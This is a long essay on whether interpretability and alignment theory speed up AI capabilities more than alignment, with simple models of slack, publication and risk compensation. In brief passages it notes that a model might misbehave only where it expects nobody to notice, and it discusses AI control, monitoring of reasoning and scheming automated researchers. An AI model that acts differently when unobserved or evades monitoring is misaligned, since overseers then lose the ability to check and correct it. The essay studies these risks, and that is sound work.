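In the formula, alignment improves a little with each bit of understanding. But alignment may not work until researchers have every insight it needs, as in the example of the ten insights, and capabilities then benefit first. Similarly, Soares guesses in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that an interpretability field successful enough to make a real difference will begin "stumbling across serious capabilities improvements before it saves us". He therefore thinks that researchers will at some point have to stop publishing.

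He offers this as a guess and makes several concessions. In 2023 he didn't think interpretability was close to such insights, he wanted the field to grow, and he thought open work on capabilities was a much more urgent problem. He also counted interpretability among the best kinds of research that many people can do in small steps.

Olah had expected the opposite order when he commented on Hubinger's essay in 2019. He thought interpretability could be useful in other ways before it helped developers design better models. Developers were already improving models effectively by trial and error and by *neural architecture search*, in which software tries out many network designs. Interpretability would need to make a lot of progress before designs based on understanding could compete. He added that he would be more cautious if interpretability already seemed to be speeding up capabilities.

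Olah and Soares could both be right about the order, because they have different benefits in mind. An auditor can use interpretability to discover that an image classifier has learned the wrong rule before anyone has built a better classifier. But the same tools may be far from good enough to show whether an AGI is deceiving its makers. Until they are, there may be a long period in which interpretability catches ordinary faults and also improves capabilities. Soares's claim is about the end of that period, so early successes in auditing are only weak evidence against it.

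### Spending understanding on larger systems

James Payor described a different problem in a comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post. He said that interpretability research tries to gain slack, and that capabilities research uses it as fuel until none is left. By slack he meant roughly how well people's understanding keeps up with the systems they build, which is a looser idea than a number of years. For instance, researchers might work out a detail of how the training signal travels through a deep network, or how to store the network's numbers less precisely so that it runs faster. Someone then uses this to build a better or larger network, which is more complicated, so the work of understanding has to begin again. Payor admitted that his examples weren't great.

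Understanding will mainly speed up capabilities only if a lack of it is holding developers back and they prefer a stronger system to a better-understood one. Robert Trager and colleagues have built a formal model of a related problem, which Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains in terms of *risk compensation*. Suppose a company can build a system with a 10% risk of disaster, and a safety breakthrough cuts this to 5%. The company may respond by building a stronger system that brings the risk back to 10%. Competition between AI companies can cancel the safety benefit completely, whereas people who wear seatbelts may take more risks, but usually not enough to cancel the benefit.

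The model also includes companies that don't respond in this way. A company that cares little about safety may already be building the strongest system it practically can. It can't trade extra safety for performance, so a breakthrough makes its system safer. Small improvements less reliably make systems safer at companies that care somewhat about safety, because these companies have been holding back performance and can now hold back less. All this assumes that the breakthrough doesn't itself make stronger systems possible. If it does, even the careless company will take some extra risk.

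The result depends on what developers hold constant. The company in the example tolerates a 10% risk, so it uses better safety techniques to gain performance rather than to reduce the risk. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, considers developers who will instead sacrifice a fixed amount of usefulness for safety, perhaps because their employees have bargained for it. Better techniques then provide more safety for the same sacrifice, and Payor's cycle doesn't start. But Redwood Research doesn't expect developers always to behave like this. It expects some to choose whatever satisfies regulators or the public, whether or not it reduces the risk much.

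Two recent models suggest how competition might affect this. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, which could represent the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate. In some cases, equally advanced firms both pause when their systems are not too far above the threshold and race when they are further above it. So competitors might not use every gain in safety to build more capable systems, but only if they haven't already gone too far beyond what they know how to make safe.

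*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing towards systems that surpass human scientists in every field. The baseline probability of catastrophe is 75%, a figure taken from someone else's scenario and not an estimate. If every company had to use 25% of its computing power for safety research instead of 5%, the risk would fall only to 53.6%. If they all slowed their capabilities research to a jointly chosen pace, it would fall to 4.1%. Part of the difference comes from an assumption that five times as much computing power makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast. The model also assumes that safety knowledge can't improve capabilities, so it provides no evidence of such spillover, but it illustrates how a race could prevent safety research from achieving much even without spillover.

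Payor also assumes that the stronger systems will be harder to understand. Hubinger reports that Olah hoped for the reverse, that researchers would understand why models worked and use that knowledge to design them deliberately. Olah thought that if this approach could beat automated search, it would speed up capabilities but also move the field towards models that people understood. If it couldn't, it wouldn't speed up capabilities, and people could still use interpretability to check models for faults. He expected the benefits to outweigh the harm. Hubinger added that even if developers take the fastest route to AGI regardless of safety, making that route safer is an improvement.

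A commenter on Soares's essay would accept capabilities being roughly six months further ahead in five years' time if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily, and did so to improve them. That trade seems reasonable if looking inside tells people what they need to know, but it may not. As one participant in the discussion with Payor replied, people may not understand an AGI even if they understand the parts it is built from. An engineer can know exactly how a transistor works without knowing what a particular program does. Hobbhahn and Chan also expect that developers would soon modify any more interpretable design by trial and error, making it less interpretable again. Olah's two outcomes leave out the possibility that understanding improves models somewhat without becoming the main way people build them. Capabilities would then speed up while the models stayed opaque.

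### Steering as a capability

Another commenter on Soares's essay called effective alignment research "very powerful capability research, almost by definition", because being able to steer a powerful AI system is a powerful ability. This blurs the distinction between capabilities and alignment. A model that learns to follow instructions may know no more chemistry than before, but it will be much more useful to people who want help with chemistry, and they will pay for it.

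*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024) makes this commercial argument. ChatGPT had to be helpful to reach 100 million users so quickly, so techniques that make AI systems do what people want have sped the industry up. The essay compares alignment research to the American Moon programme, which used technology very similar to that needed to land rockets on Soviet cities. Its author suspects that commercial interests steer idealistic researchers towards safety work that companies can also use to build better products.

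Some alignment research would advance capabilities even in the strict sense. The commenter on Soares's essay gives the example of studying whether a system keeps its goals as it repeatedly improves itself. To test this, researchers would need a small self-improving system, even if they confined it to a simple artificial world. Anyone could then try the successful techniques on a larger, unconfined system.

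The main reply is that people should want alignment to have commercial value. The *alignment tax* is the performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system aligned. If aligned systems work better, the tax is negative, and even developers who don't care about alignment have a reason to adopt alignment methods. Nanda similarly thinks that using interpretability to guide training on human feedback could easily improve both capabilities and alignment. He thinks researchers should practise it to find out whether it works or merely makes failures harder to see.

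Whether it is worth developing alignment methods that also speed up capabilities depends on how long the methods keep working. If the techniques that make today's models helpful also work on AGI, companies will develop alignment in the course of making money. *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* predicts that these techniques will fail all at once when a system becomes capable enough to reflect on itself and its safeguards. In that case, the techniques would have brought AGI closer without doing much to align it.

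### If capabilities advance mainly through scale

These arguments are weaker if capabilities improve mainly because companies use more computing power and data to train larger networks. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves say that most past advances came from broad insights and trial and error rather than a detailed understanding of networks. The computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" from the history of AI is that simple methods that make use of more computing power eventually beat specialised ones built on human knowledge. If so, many clever designs inspired by interpretability will not matter in the end.

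Understanding can still make scaling more effective. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the example of how transformers represent word order. The early method didn't work well for very long texts, and enlarging it would not have been enough. Researchers studied what the models had learned and found methods that did scale. Elliot Mckernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, cites DeepMind's Chinchilla project, which found a better rule for how model size should grow with the available computing power and used it to train a model that outperformed its competitors. The rule is more a scaling law than an explanation of how models work, but the project shows that companies can waste a lot of computing power by scaling in the wrong way.

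Gains in efficiency can also be roughly compared with growth in computing power. If the account of superposition did cut the computing power needed for a model to a tenth, a company could train new models as though it had ten times as many computers. In Gan's model, computing power doubles every six months, so it grows tenfold in about 20 months. The finding would then be equivalent to up to 20 months of growth, or less if someone would soon have found it anyway. Bushnaq's argument therefore holds if present designs are as wasteful as he thinks. Scaling also makes trial and error more expensive. A commenter on Soares's essay reports a suggestion that companies might turn to interpretability for ideas once they can no longer afford to try so many changes on full-sized models.

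Soares's claim about the order matters less if scale alone is enough to reach AGI. Interpretability might then still be too weak to help either alignment or capabilities when AGI arrives, and the problem would be that it had progressed too slowly.

The strength of Payor's argument depends on what limits the scale of AI systems. If companies already build the largest systems that their money and chips allow, more understanding won't persuade them to build larger ones, although it could help them use their chips more efficiently. If they are holding back because they don't trust their systems, understanding them better may persuade them to go ahead. This second case has become more relevant since Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing capabilities development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. If a pause lasts only until developers feel they understand their systems,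 a slight gain in understanding could end it too early.

The argument about steering is the strongest, because scale costs money and companies raise much of it by making models that do what customers ask. However, training on human feedback, which helped make ChatGPT useful, required very little knowledge of how the network worked inside. The best evidence for this argument therefore shows that alignment techniques can speed up the industry, but not that understanding does.

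## The case that it depends on how far the knowledge is from a recipe

Some people think the effect of a piece of understanding depends mainly on how much work remains before anyone can build something with it. Training on human feedback could speed up the industry because it was already a procedure that a company with a language model, some paid judges and enough computers could run. Logical induction, the theory of mathematical uncertainty that MIRI valued highly, doesn't give companies a procedure they can use. If these people are right, researchers who study the foundations of reasoning could help alignment for years before they help anyone build AGI, but someone who finds the last missing part of a powerful system should expect developers to use it immediately.

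If this is right, people who expect understanding to favour alignment and people who expect it to speed up capabilities may have different findings in mind. Researchers could also choose projects by how far the findings would be from a recipe, which they can partly judge because they can often say what a finding still lacks.

### The steps between an insight and a recipe

Programs that recognise objects in photographs rely heavily on probability theory, which Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat began to work out in letters in 1654. To build these programs, people still had to turn the theory into a usable algorithm, write software that ran it efficiently, collect data, obtain enough computing power and test the results.

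Probability theory is easiest to see in the algorithm. A typical classifier gives each possible label a probability, and its error on a picture is −ln(*P*), where *P* is the probability it gave to the correct label. For a picture of a cat, the error is about 0.22 if it gave "cat" 80%, and about 2.3 if it gave "cat" only 10%, so confident mistakes increase the error a lot. The network with the smallest total error is the one that makes the whole set of correct labels most probable. But knowing this isn't enough to adjust the millions of numbers inside the network. People also needed gradient descent and a fast way to calculate which direction to move each number.

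The remaining steps involve less theory but can take just as long. Programmers have to make the calculation run fast on chips and keep small rounding errors from ruining it. Someone has to label a great many photographs and pay for the computers. The team then tests the network on new photographs, because it may only have memorised the old ones. If it does badly, they usually have to go back to an earlier step.

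How far a finding is from a recipe depends partly on what its readers already have. Fu and colleagues could turn the work on induction heads into a better network component within the year because they already had a rival design to improve, data to train it on and tests that it failed. Garrabrant and colleagues supplied an algorithm with their theory, but it was so inefficient that better software would hardly have made it usable.

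Even a company that has everything else can take a while to turn a promising result into a product. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 his colleagues got the first results that convinced them they could scale up the training of models that reason in text before answering. OpenAI released the first such product, o1-preview, in September 2024. It hid the model's reasoning from users, mainly to avoid coming under pressure to train the reasoning itself, which would have made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. OpenAI also wanted to prevent "distillation", in which competitors train their own models on another model's output. A competitor that understood the general idea might still have wanted the reasoning text as training data.

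Alignment researchers can supply these later steps too. *Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) lists alignment work that has advanced capabilities or plausibly will. Methods that help people check a model's outputs can catch misbehaviour, but they can also produce better training data once people can't label the outputs correctly unaided. Interpretability researchers can change what a network does by adjusting its internal activity, and developers could use this to get more capable behaviour from it. Techniques for extracting a model's knowledge might let people learn about protein folding from AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins.

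Most of Ngo's examples are techniques that someone can apply to an existing model. The exception is MIRI's agent foundations, and there he says only that MIRI thought its work could advance capabilities. This is roughly what we would expect if distance from a recipe mattered. But the list is short, and the influence of recent techniques is much easier to trace than that of old theories, because nobody records how much a new training method owes to what its inventors learned as students.

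### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares's two comparisons from 2018 describe opposite outcomes for theoretical work on alignment. In the harmless outcome, the work resembles interval arithmetic, which keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number. The computer has to do each calculation twice, so the method can't make anything faster.

If MIRI's results were like this, developers could continue much as before, with a better idea of what their systems were doing. Soares suggested that descendants of today's deep learning might be the easiest route both to an AGI that nobody can align and to one that people can align. In that case, he thought MIRI should spread its results as widely as possible, so that capabilities researchers would adopt and build on them.

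Probability theory illustrates the more worrying outcome. A programmer can now build an image classifier without thinking much about probability, because the software already includes the error formula, but researchers still use the theory to think about their algorithms. A theory of how to direct a powerful system might similarly lead to capabilities research that the theory's inventors never considered. Soares was much less sure that publishing such a theory widely would do good.

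These comparisons somewhat weaken the idea that distance from practical use is what matters. Interval arithmetic is much closer to practical use than probability theory was in 1654, and programmers can use it now. It is safe because it uses extra computation to provide a guarantee. Probability theory was extremely remote from any machine, yet it turned out to matter far more. The relevant distance must therefore be the distance to a recipe for greater capabilities, and some ideas never get closer to one however much people develop them.

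MIRI's plans show how theory can move closer to a recipe. In 2018 Soares said its researchers were looking for entirely new foundations for optimisation, the process by which a program searches for better solutions. They wanted these foundations to be as broadly applicable as gradient descent but, unlike it, transparent from the start. They weren't trying to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency, and he didn't expect their algorithms to classify pictures of cats any time soon. But if they had succeeded completely, their remote theory would have become a new general method for producing capable systems.

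### Fitting the dangerous parts last

A long review posted under Ngo's essay recommends that researchers who want to understand agents begin with the parts of the theory that don't immediately let anyone build one. People assembling a dangerous machine should likewise fit the parts that make it dangerous last, if they can. Someone assembling a circular saw, for example, would fit the guard and the switch before the blade. An alignment researcher might study how a system could represent what a person wants before studying how it could learn more efficiently.

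If the early work shows that alignment is harder than people thought, working in this order gives them a chance to stop before they learn how to build a working system. It also gives alignment researchers time to use the early results while capabilities researchers can't do much with them.

The last idea needed for AGI is dangerous only because the others are already known. Suppose a recipe for AGI lacks five ideas. A group could publish four of them, correctly pointing out each time that nobody could build AGI with the result, and whoever found the fifth would then have a complete recipe. That person might work for a company that had never agreed to develop the ideas in any particular order. Leaving the dangerous part until last works well for one team that controls all the research, but less well for a field in which anyone can add that part.

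The reviewer thinks it still applies to some extent, but that urgency may have made it moot. Unless campaigns to pause AI are massively successful, researchers may have to make their theories of alignment applicable quite soon. They would then have to work on the applicable parts alongside the foundations rather than after them.

### A simple model of publication

A small model helps to separate distance from the other things that matter. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

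Suppose that researchers publish an insight. Let *p* be the chance that the insight lies on the path that developers take to AGI, and let *r* be the number of years before someone else would have found it. On average, publication brings AGI forward by *pr* years. Let *q* be the chance that alignment researchers use the insight, and *s* the number of years it saves them if they do. Alignment then comes forward by *qs* years on average, and slack changes by *qs* − *pr*. (The earlier formula about interpretability used *p* and *q* for rates of progress. Here they are probabilities.)

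| Insight | Alignment brought forward (*qs*) | AGI brought forward (*pr*) | Change in slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant theory | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 years | 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 years | +0.2 years |
| Last missing piece | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 years | 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 years | −0.4 years |
| Equally close to a recipe, but scaling already suffices | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 years | 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075 years | +0.425 years |

The distant theory has only a 2% chance of being on the path to AGI. If it is, publishing it would bring AGI five years sooner, because few other people are looking for it. Developers probably need the last missing piece, but so many of them are looking for it that someone else would find it in 18 months. The third insight is just as close to working code and others would find it just as soon, but developers are unlikely to need it because they can reach AGI by enlarging the systems they have.

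The insights in the last two rows are equally far from a recipe, but publication increases slack in one case and reduces it in the other. With these numbers, publication increases slack if *p* is below one third and reduces it if *p* is higher, so someone who knew only that an insight was nearly ready to use couldn't tell whether to publish it. For the distant theory, the threshold is 6%, and probably no one can reliably tell a 2% chance from a 6% chance for an event decades away.

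Distance can also make the theory less useful for alignment. Soares said that sharing MIRI's early work wouldn't help many people, just as most scientists didn't need to read Faraday's notebooks and could wait for Maxwell's equations. If the chance that alignment researchers use the distant theory is 5% instead of 30%, publication reduces slack by 0.05 years. Writing the theory up more clearly would help them, but it would help everyone else too. Archimedes did useful work in calculus some two thousand years before people could easily teach it, and once they could, they used it for all sorts of things.

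#### Whether scaling already suffices

Pachocki partly supports the third row. He says that computing power drives progress in AI, that OpenAI began taking this seriously in about 2017, and that he sees new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling". Important improvements in algorithms also tend to accompany access to computing power. If he is right, most individual insights have little effect on when AGI arrives, because companies that keep enlarging their systems will soon find what they need.

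Reasoning models suggest that this explanation is incomplete. OpenAI's researchers had to find a scalable way to train them before they could use more computing power. A working method published a few years earlier might have supplied a missing piece. The link between algorithms and computing power could also arise because companies with large computers can afford to hire many of the people who look for better algorithms. Pachocki is well placed to know what drove OpenAI's progress, but he helped lead a company that had bet on scaling, so he may be inclined to credit it.

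The path isn't fixed either. In *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Pachocki as saying that people can steer progress in capabilities and have so far mostly steered it towards AI systems that improve their successors. Pachocki himself says that OpenAI could probably make its models better at mathematics by concentrating on it, but that the company considers automated research more urgent. An insight into mathematical reasoning might therefore be close to a recipe and still go unused. If OpenAI changed its priorities, perhaps because of an impressive publication, *p* would rise even though the insight stayed the same.

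#### What the model leaves out

The model uses averages, which can hide most of what matters. Publishing the distant theory adds 0.2 years of slack on average, from a 30% chance of gaining one year and a 2% chance of losing five. If slack is already two years, the extra year is unnecessary, and publication only adds a 2% chance of disaster. If slack is minus six months, losing five more years hardly matters, and the gain turns failure into success in about 29% of cases (assuming the two chances are independent). Publishing would be foolish in the first situation and very valuable in the second, and nobody knows which one we are in.

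It also assumes that every step determines when AGI arrives. An insight on the path to AGI doesn't bring AGI forward by *r* years if developers are waiting for something else, such as a power station. Soares makes the same point about alignment in his later argument about serial research, where saving time on a part that isn't holding up the rest doesn't finish the work sooner.

Another omission affects the third row. Pachocki expects progress in AI to be increasingly limited by how confident developers are that they can monitor their systems. If he's right, a better way of monitoring could bring AGI forward without adding anything to the recipe. A 5% chance might then be far too low for the kind of insight alignment researchers most want to publish.

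Finally, the model covers only one publication at a time. In the example of the five missing ideas, *p* for the fifth is high only because people have already found the other four. Someone who estimated each idea's effect separately and added up the estimates could count the same harm several times or leave most of it out.

### Judging the distance in advance

Researchers can use any of this only if they can estimate how far a finding is from a recipe. Ngo doubts that they can usually sort research by its effects. Great research often connects ideas from several fields, and the connections become clear only as the work goes on. Early physicists studied the motions of the stars and found laws for objects on Earth, and Darwin's work on barnacles and finches led him to principles that apply to all life. Ngo expects big breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to be useful in many ways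 as well.

MIRI worried about this even for logical induction. Anna Salamon, a board member, recalled that MIRI "tried paranoidly" to check that the theory wasn't dangerous before releasing it, although it involved only a moderate amount of mathematics and no practical engineering. Two years later, Soares said that machine-learning researchers weren't using it, which is mild evidence that MIRI was right to think the theory was far from a recipe. But he also thought it very hard to know what ideas might follow five or ten years after an insight, so by his standard two years was too soon to tell.

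Identifying what a finding lacks now is easier than predicting how soon it will become available. Sometimes the finding lacks computing power, which grows whether or not anyone works on the idea. If available computing power doubles every six months, a method that needs a thousand times more computing power than is available today will be practical in about five years, so a researcher's judgment that it is safely theoretical would hold only until then.

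Other algorithms are so slow that bigger computers barely help. Suppose each extra symbol in a problem doubles the time an algorithm needs. Doubling the computing power then allows one more symbol, and a thousandfold increase allows about ten. Someone would need a new idea to make such an algorithm practical, and no one can predict when that will happen. Researchers can therefore be more confident that a theory will stay impractical if its known algorithms scale this badly than if they only need more computing power than is available now, though someone could still find a much faster algorithm.

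How far an insight is from a recipe also depends on who might try to turn it into one. Ngo thinks the common comparison between the small number of alignment researchers and the very large number of people in machine learning is misleading, because most machine-learning research improves performance on narrow tasks in ways that are unlikely to generalise very far. He calls this applications research and counts it as neither alignment nor capabilities. Fewer people may therefore be trying to turn insights into AGI than the totals suggest. This lowers *p* somewhat, but perhaps not by much, since one reader at a well-equipped company is enough to make use of an insight.

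### If AGI is close

Soares thought in 2018 that possible spillover from MIRI's theory would matter less if deep learning was already on the brink of AGI, because new theory would have little time to influence capabilities research. Most of the theory's effect would then come from whatever people could apply directly to deep learning systems.

Suppose developers would need *d* years to turn a theory into a working system, and AGI would arrive in *T* years without the theory. Publishing the theory can't make AGI arrive sooner than *d* years from now, so it brings AGI forward by at most *T* − *d* years. If *d* is 15 and *T* is 30, AGI could arrive up to 15 years earlier. If *T* is 10 instead, publication doesn't speed up AGI at all, because AGI arrives before anyone has finished turning the theory into a recipe.

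Alignment researchers also need time to apply the theory. If they too would take 15 years and AGI is ten years away, the theory is harmless but useless. Short timelines favour publishing only if alignment researchers can use the theory sooner than developers can. This is possible, since someone might use a theory of goals to inspect an existing network long before anyone could use it to design a better one. But a theory that applies directly to existing networks is no longer very far from a recipe, and developers may find uses for it too.

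Soares refused to rely on the argument because he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI was near. Many people at MIRI thought short timelines at least plausible, but they disagreed and were very uncertain. In the model, if someone is 80% confident that AGI will arrive too soon for the theory to affect it, and gives the theory a 10% chance of lying on the path otherwise, the overall chance is 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%. This is the figure for the distant theory in the table. If the person's confidence in short timelines falls to 40%, the chance rises to 0.6 × 0.1, or 6%, and the benefit disappears. So the case for publishing a harmless-looking theory can depend almost entirely on a forecast about AGI.

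That forecast has changed since 2018. Pachocki now expects that, if AI continues on its current path, systems will increasingly drive their own development in the next few years. If so, there is a stronger reason than Soares had to think that slow-moving theory won't affect capabilities in time. But such systems might also help turn a theory into a recipe faster than people have in the past, which would weaken the argument.

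### When AI systems do some of the research

In September 2026, OpenAI said that its AI agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers worked (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*). The figure is the company's own, and it measures work rather than progress. Agents can spend many days on experiments that nobody needed.

Even taken at face value, it doesn't mean that an idea becomes a product four times as fast. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that turning an idea into a working system used to take 12 months: four to decide what to try, four to write and correct code, and four to wait for training runs. If agents make the coding four times as fast, the total falls to nine months. If they also make the decisions four times as fast, it falls to six. The training runs still take four months unless someone buys more computers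 or makes the runs more efficient. The time saved therefore depends on which steps the agents can do.

If AI agents made theories easier to implement, someone would be more likely to try a published one. A company that would never assign ten engineers to an obscure idea might have agents try it over a weekend. Suppose this raises *p* for the distant theory from 2% to 10%. If agents are equally good at having new ideas, other people would also find the theory sooner, and *r* might fall from five years to one. AGI would still arrive 0.1 years earlier on average, so publication would be no more harmful than before. If agents can carry out ideas but not originate them, *r* stays at five years, AGI arrives half a year earlier on average, and publication reduces slack by 0.2 years instead of adding 0.2.

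The second possibility seems more likely at first. Pachocki says that current algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. It is much easier to check whether a program runs or a model scores higher on a test than to judge whether a new theory of agency is any good. So for a time, agents may help most with the steps that used to keep theory safely far from a recipe.

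Agents could also help alignment researchers use the theory. If they doubled the chance of this to 60%, the loss of 0.2 years would become a gain of 0.1. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* considers AI systems that can do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People with such systems could do at least as well as they would with human labour alone, but much faster. The essay first discusses the problem of evaluating the results, which could arise even if the systems weren't scheming. A capabilities team can train a model and see whether it improves, but an alignment team may have no comparable test for how a much stronger system will behave. It could therefore produce a lot of research without knowing which parts to trust.

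Ngo is more hopeful. If alignment depends on fundamental science, he expects big breakthroughs to be fairly simple and easy to recognise, more like a new physics theory that makes precise predictions than a huge program that people have to check line by line. People could therefore verify what automated researchers had found. Capabilities researchers would presumably recognise such a breakthrough just as easily, and would have their own agents to try it out.

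Pachocki says nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, meaning how a system's training carries over to new situations. He considers this the fundamental challenge of alignment, and thinks people are unlikely to develop such a theory soon without more powerful AI. If he is right, one of the theories alignment most needs will arrive when AI systems can also turn theories into working code faster than people can.

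## The case that it depends on which part is understood

The example of interval arithmetic suggests that an idea's subject can matter as much as how close the idea is to working code. Understanding how a system learns may mostly help people build better learners, while understanding its goals may mostly help them direct it. If so, researchers who chose the right parts to study could learn a great deal about intelligence without bringing AGI much closer.

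### Cognition, behaviour and the worst case

In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo proposes sorting research by its approach instead of its effects. He asks whether the research studies a system's cognition or only its behaviour, and whether it aims to improve the system's average performance or to prevent its worst.

The contrast between behaviour and cognition comes from psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, behaviourists such as B. F. Skinner held that scientists couldn't study mental states and should describe patterns of behaviour instead. Skinner explained language as responses to stimuli. Noam Chomsky objected that this couldn't account for the huge range of new sentences people can handle, and psychologists eventually went back to studying the mind alongside behaviour. Ngo thinks machine learning today resembles psychology in the 1950s. Most researchers study how training data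 determines what a model does, which makes sense for narrow tasks. But when a model behaves consistently across many tasks, it is hard to predict without knowing what goes on inside it.

The worst case needs separate attention because serious misbehaviour may be very rare. If a system misbehaves in ten cases out of a million, its average score falls by only a thousandth of a percentage point, but those may be the ten cases in which it expected nobody to notice. Ngo compares this to computer security. Ideally, every programmer would build security in from the start, but it takes different skills and usually doesn't happen unless some team has it as a main priority.

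Ngo combines the two distinctions in a table, to which he adds a row for engineering, where people try to make things work without necessarily understanding them. The examples are his:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | Training on human feedback | Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause failures) |
| Science of behaviour | Optimisation science (how training methods work) | Scalable oversight (helping people check work they couldn't judge alone) | AI control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it tried) |
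| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts inside a network) | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

He classifies work near the top left as capabilities research and work near the bottom right as alignment research, though he admits that the exact placement of each field is subjective.

On this view, it matters which part of AI researchers study, as well as whether they study it scientifically. An *optimiser* is the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers during training, such as gradient descent. Ngo expects that most work on understanding optimisers will lead to better optimisers rather than to an understanding of the models they produce. Suppose someone explains why training wastes half its steps and shows how to avoid it. A company can then train a model with half the computing power, but an auditor knows no more than before about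 the model's goals.

The examples so far are a weak test of the table. The discovery of induction heads came from mechanistic interpretability, which is close to the alignment corner, yet Fu and colleagues used it to build a better network. Logical induction is in that corner and has no known spillover, but this could be because of its position in the table or because it is very far from a recipe.

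The review posted under *Defining alignment research* revises both distinctions and adds more. The reviewer points out that researchers can look inside an algorithm and still report only that performance rises when they change a number, and argues that they should explain the mechanism. The reviewer prefers to ask whether a method is *robust*, meaning that it works even when a single failure is unacceptable. A fragile method works only if people can correct the system after each failure until they are satisfied. The reviewer also wants research to be precise, ideally mathematical, though precision alone isn't enough, as scaling laws show.

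The reviewer also adds that research has to explain humans as well as AI systems, because alignment is a relation between an AI system and the humans it serves. Humans are already confused about what they prefer, or what it would mean to solve a problem without undesirable side effects. The reviewer would like a single theory of agents that applies to both humans and AI systems.

According to the review, most of these virtues are useful for capabilities too, but shallow, fragile methods are often enough to advance capabilities and probably won't be enough for alignment. This is close to the asymmetry argument and has the same gap, because capabilities researchers could still get more out of such research.

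### Learning and steering in the brain

The brain is a better test of whether it matters which part is understood. Nobody fully understands how the brain learns or where its motives come from, and a programmer could in principle code either.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain according to whether each part *learns from scratch*, meaning that it starts with nothing useful in it, like an empty memory or a neural network whose numbers are random at first. Byrnes thinks more than 90% of the human brain learns this way, including the cortex, the folded outer layer that deals with perception, language and planning. He calls these parts the *learning subsystem*. He calls the rest the *steering subsystem*, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, small regions deep in the brain. Its circuits evolved for particular purposes, and they supply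 the drives that make people enjoy food, dislike pain and look for friends.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes says the brain runs a variation on *model-based reinforcement learning* that nobody has yet invented. Such a system learns a model of the world, uses it to predict the results of its possible actions, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Programmers who built an AGI this way could write whatever *reward function* they wanted into its code, which is the rule that assigns a value to each outcome.

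A made-up household robot shows how the two parts differ. The robot gets 10 points for drying a wet floor and loses one point for every minute it takes. A careful plan takes five minutes and earns 5 points. A quick plan takes two minutes, knocks over a vase and earns 8 points, so the robot chooses the quick plan. A better model of the world would make the robot more certain that the vase will break, but wouldn't change its choice. If the programmers also deduct 20 points for breaking things, the quick plan scores −12 and the robot chooses the careful one.

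Byrnes thinks the learning subsystem is close to a recipe for AGI. He believes the cortex uses much the same learning algorithm for vision, movement and reasoning. Anyone who discovered that algorithm could write it as a program, and companies already have most of what is needed to run it, including the data centres, software and engineers they use for other kinds of AI. He guesses that such a system could start from random numbers and reach adult human competence after months of training. But he expects the details of how the cortex learns to be almost no help with alignment, because nobody can work out from them what to put in the reward function.

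Byrnes argues that human motives, including the better ones, start in the steering subsystem, partly because of how learning algorithms work. If programmers always set the reward to zero for MuZero, a program that learns to play games, it will act at random forever and never develop an aim such as fighting for justice. He also notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that organise aggression, and others that organise parenting and social behaviour. The rodent evidence is more relevant, because the MuZero example shows only that one kind of learner has no aims unless someone supplies them, and the brain might not be that kind of learner.

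Many scientists reject the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes counts most evolutionary psychologists among them, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think evolution equipped the mind with specialised innate modules. Others think evolution "pretrained" the cortex, so that it can do useful things from the start. If either group is right, knowing how the cortex learns would help engineers build AI less than Byrnes fears, because they would also have to recover what evolution put there. Some human values might also be built into the cortex, in which case studying it would help alignment more than he expects.

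### The dispute with Dileep George

Dileep George, a researcher in AI and neuroscience, has spent much of his career studying the cortex, the part of the brain that Byrnes would rather leave until later. He and Byrnes both doubt that language models are the right kind of algorithm for AGI, and suspect that the cortex's learning algorithm is. George has compared language models to airships, which were far ahead of airplanes until the Wright brothers' approach overtook them.

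In the World Economic Forum's *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us* (2016), George explained why he wasn't alarmed. He expected human-level AI to take many years and several fundamental discoveries. Each step would interest the public and could make money, so researchers would probably share and celebrate it, as they would a robot that could treat Ebola patients. He also thought it very unlikely that a robot clever enough to find a way to dry up the world's oceans would fail to understand why that would be a problem. In his view, researchers would have to make computers act with common sense before they reached even the first level of AI. George still acknowledged some risk. He supported government help for people who lose their jobs to automation, and his company, Vicarious, had contributed to an open letter on research priorities for AI.

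George returned to the subject in a 2024 interview, The Trajectory's *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*. Byrnes published a long reply disputing George's suggestion that people will notice and adapt to problems as AI gradually develops.

Their main disagreement is about common sense. George thinks a system that understood the world well enough to be dangerous would also understand what people meant. Byrnes agrees but thinks the system might not care, just as the robot in the example knew that the vase would break. He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can be very competent and understand other people well without being kind to them. If he is right, the learning subsystem could provide everything George means by common sense, and the system could still be dangerous.

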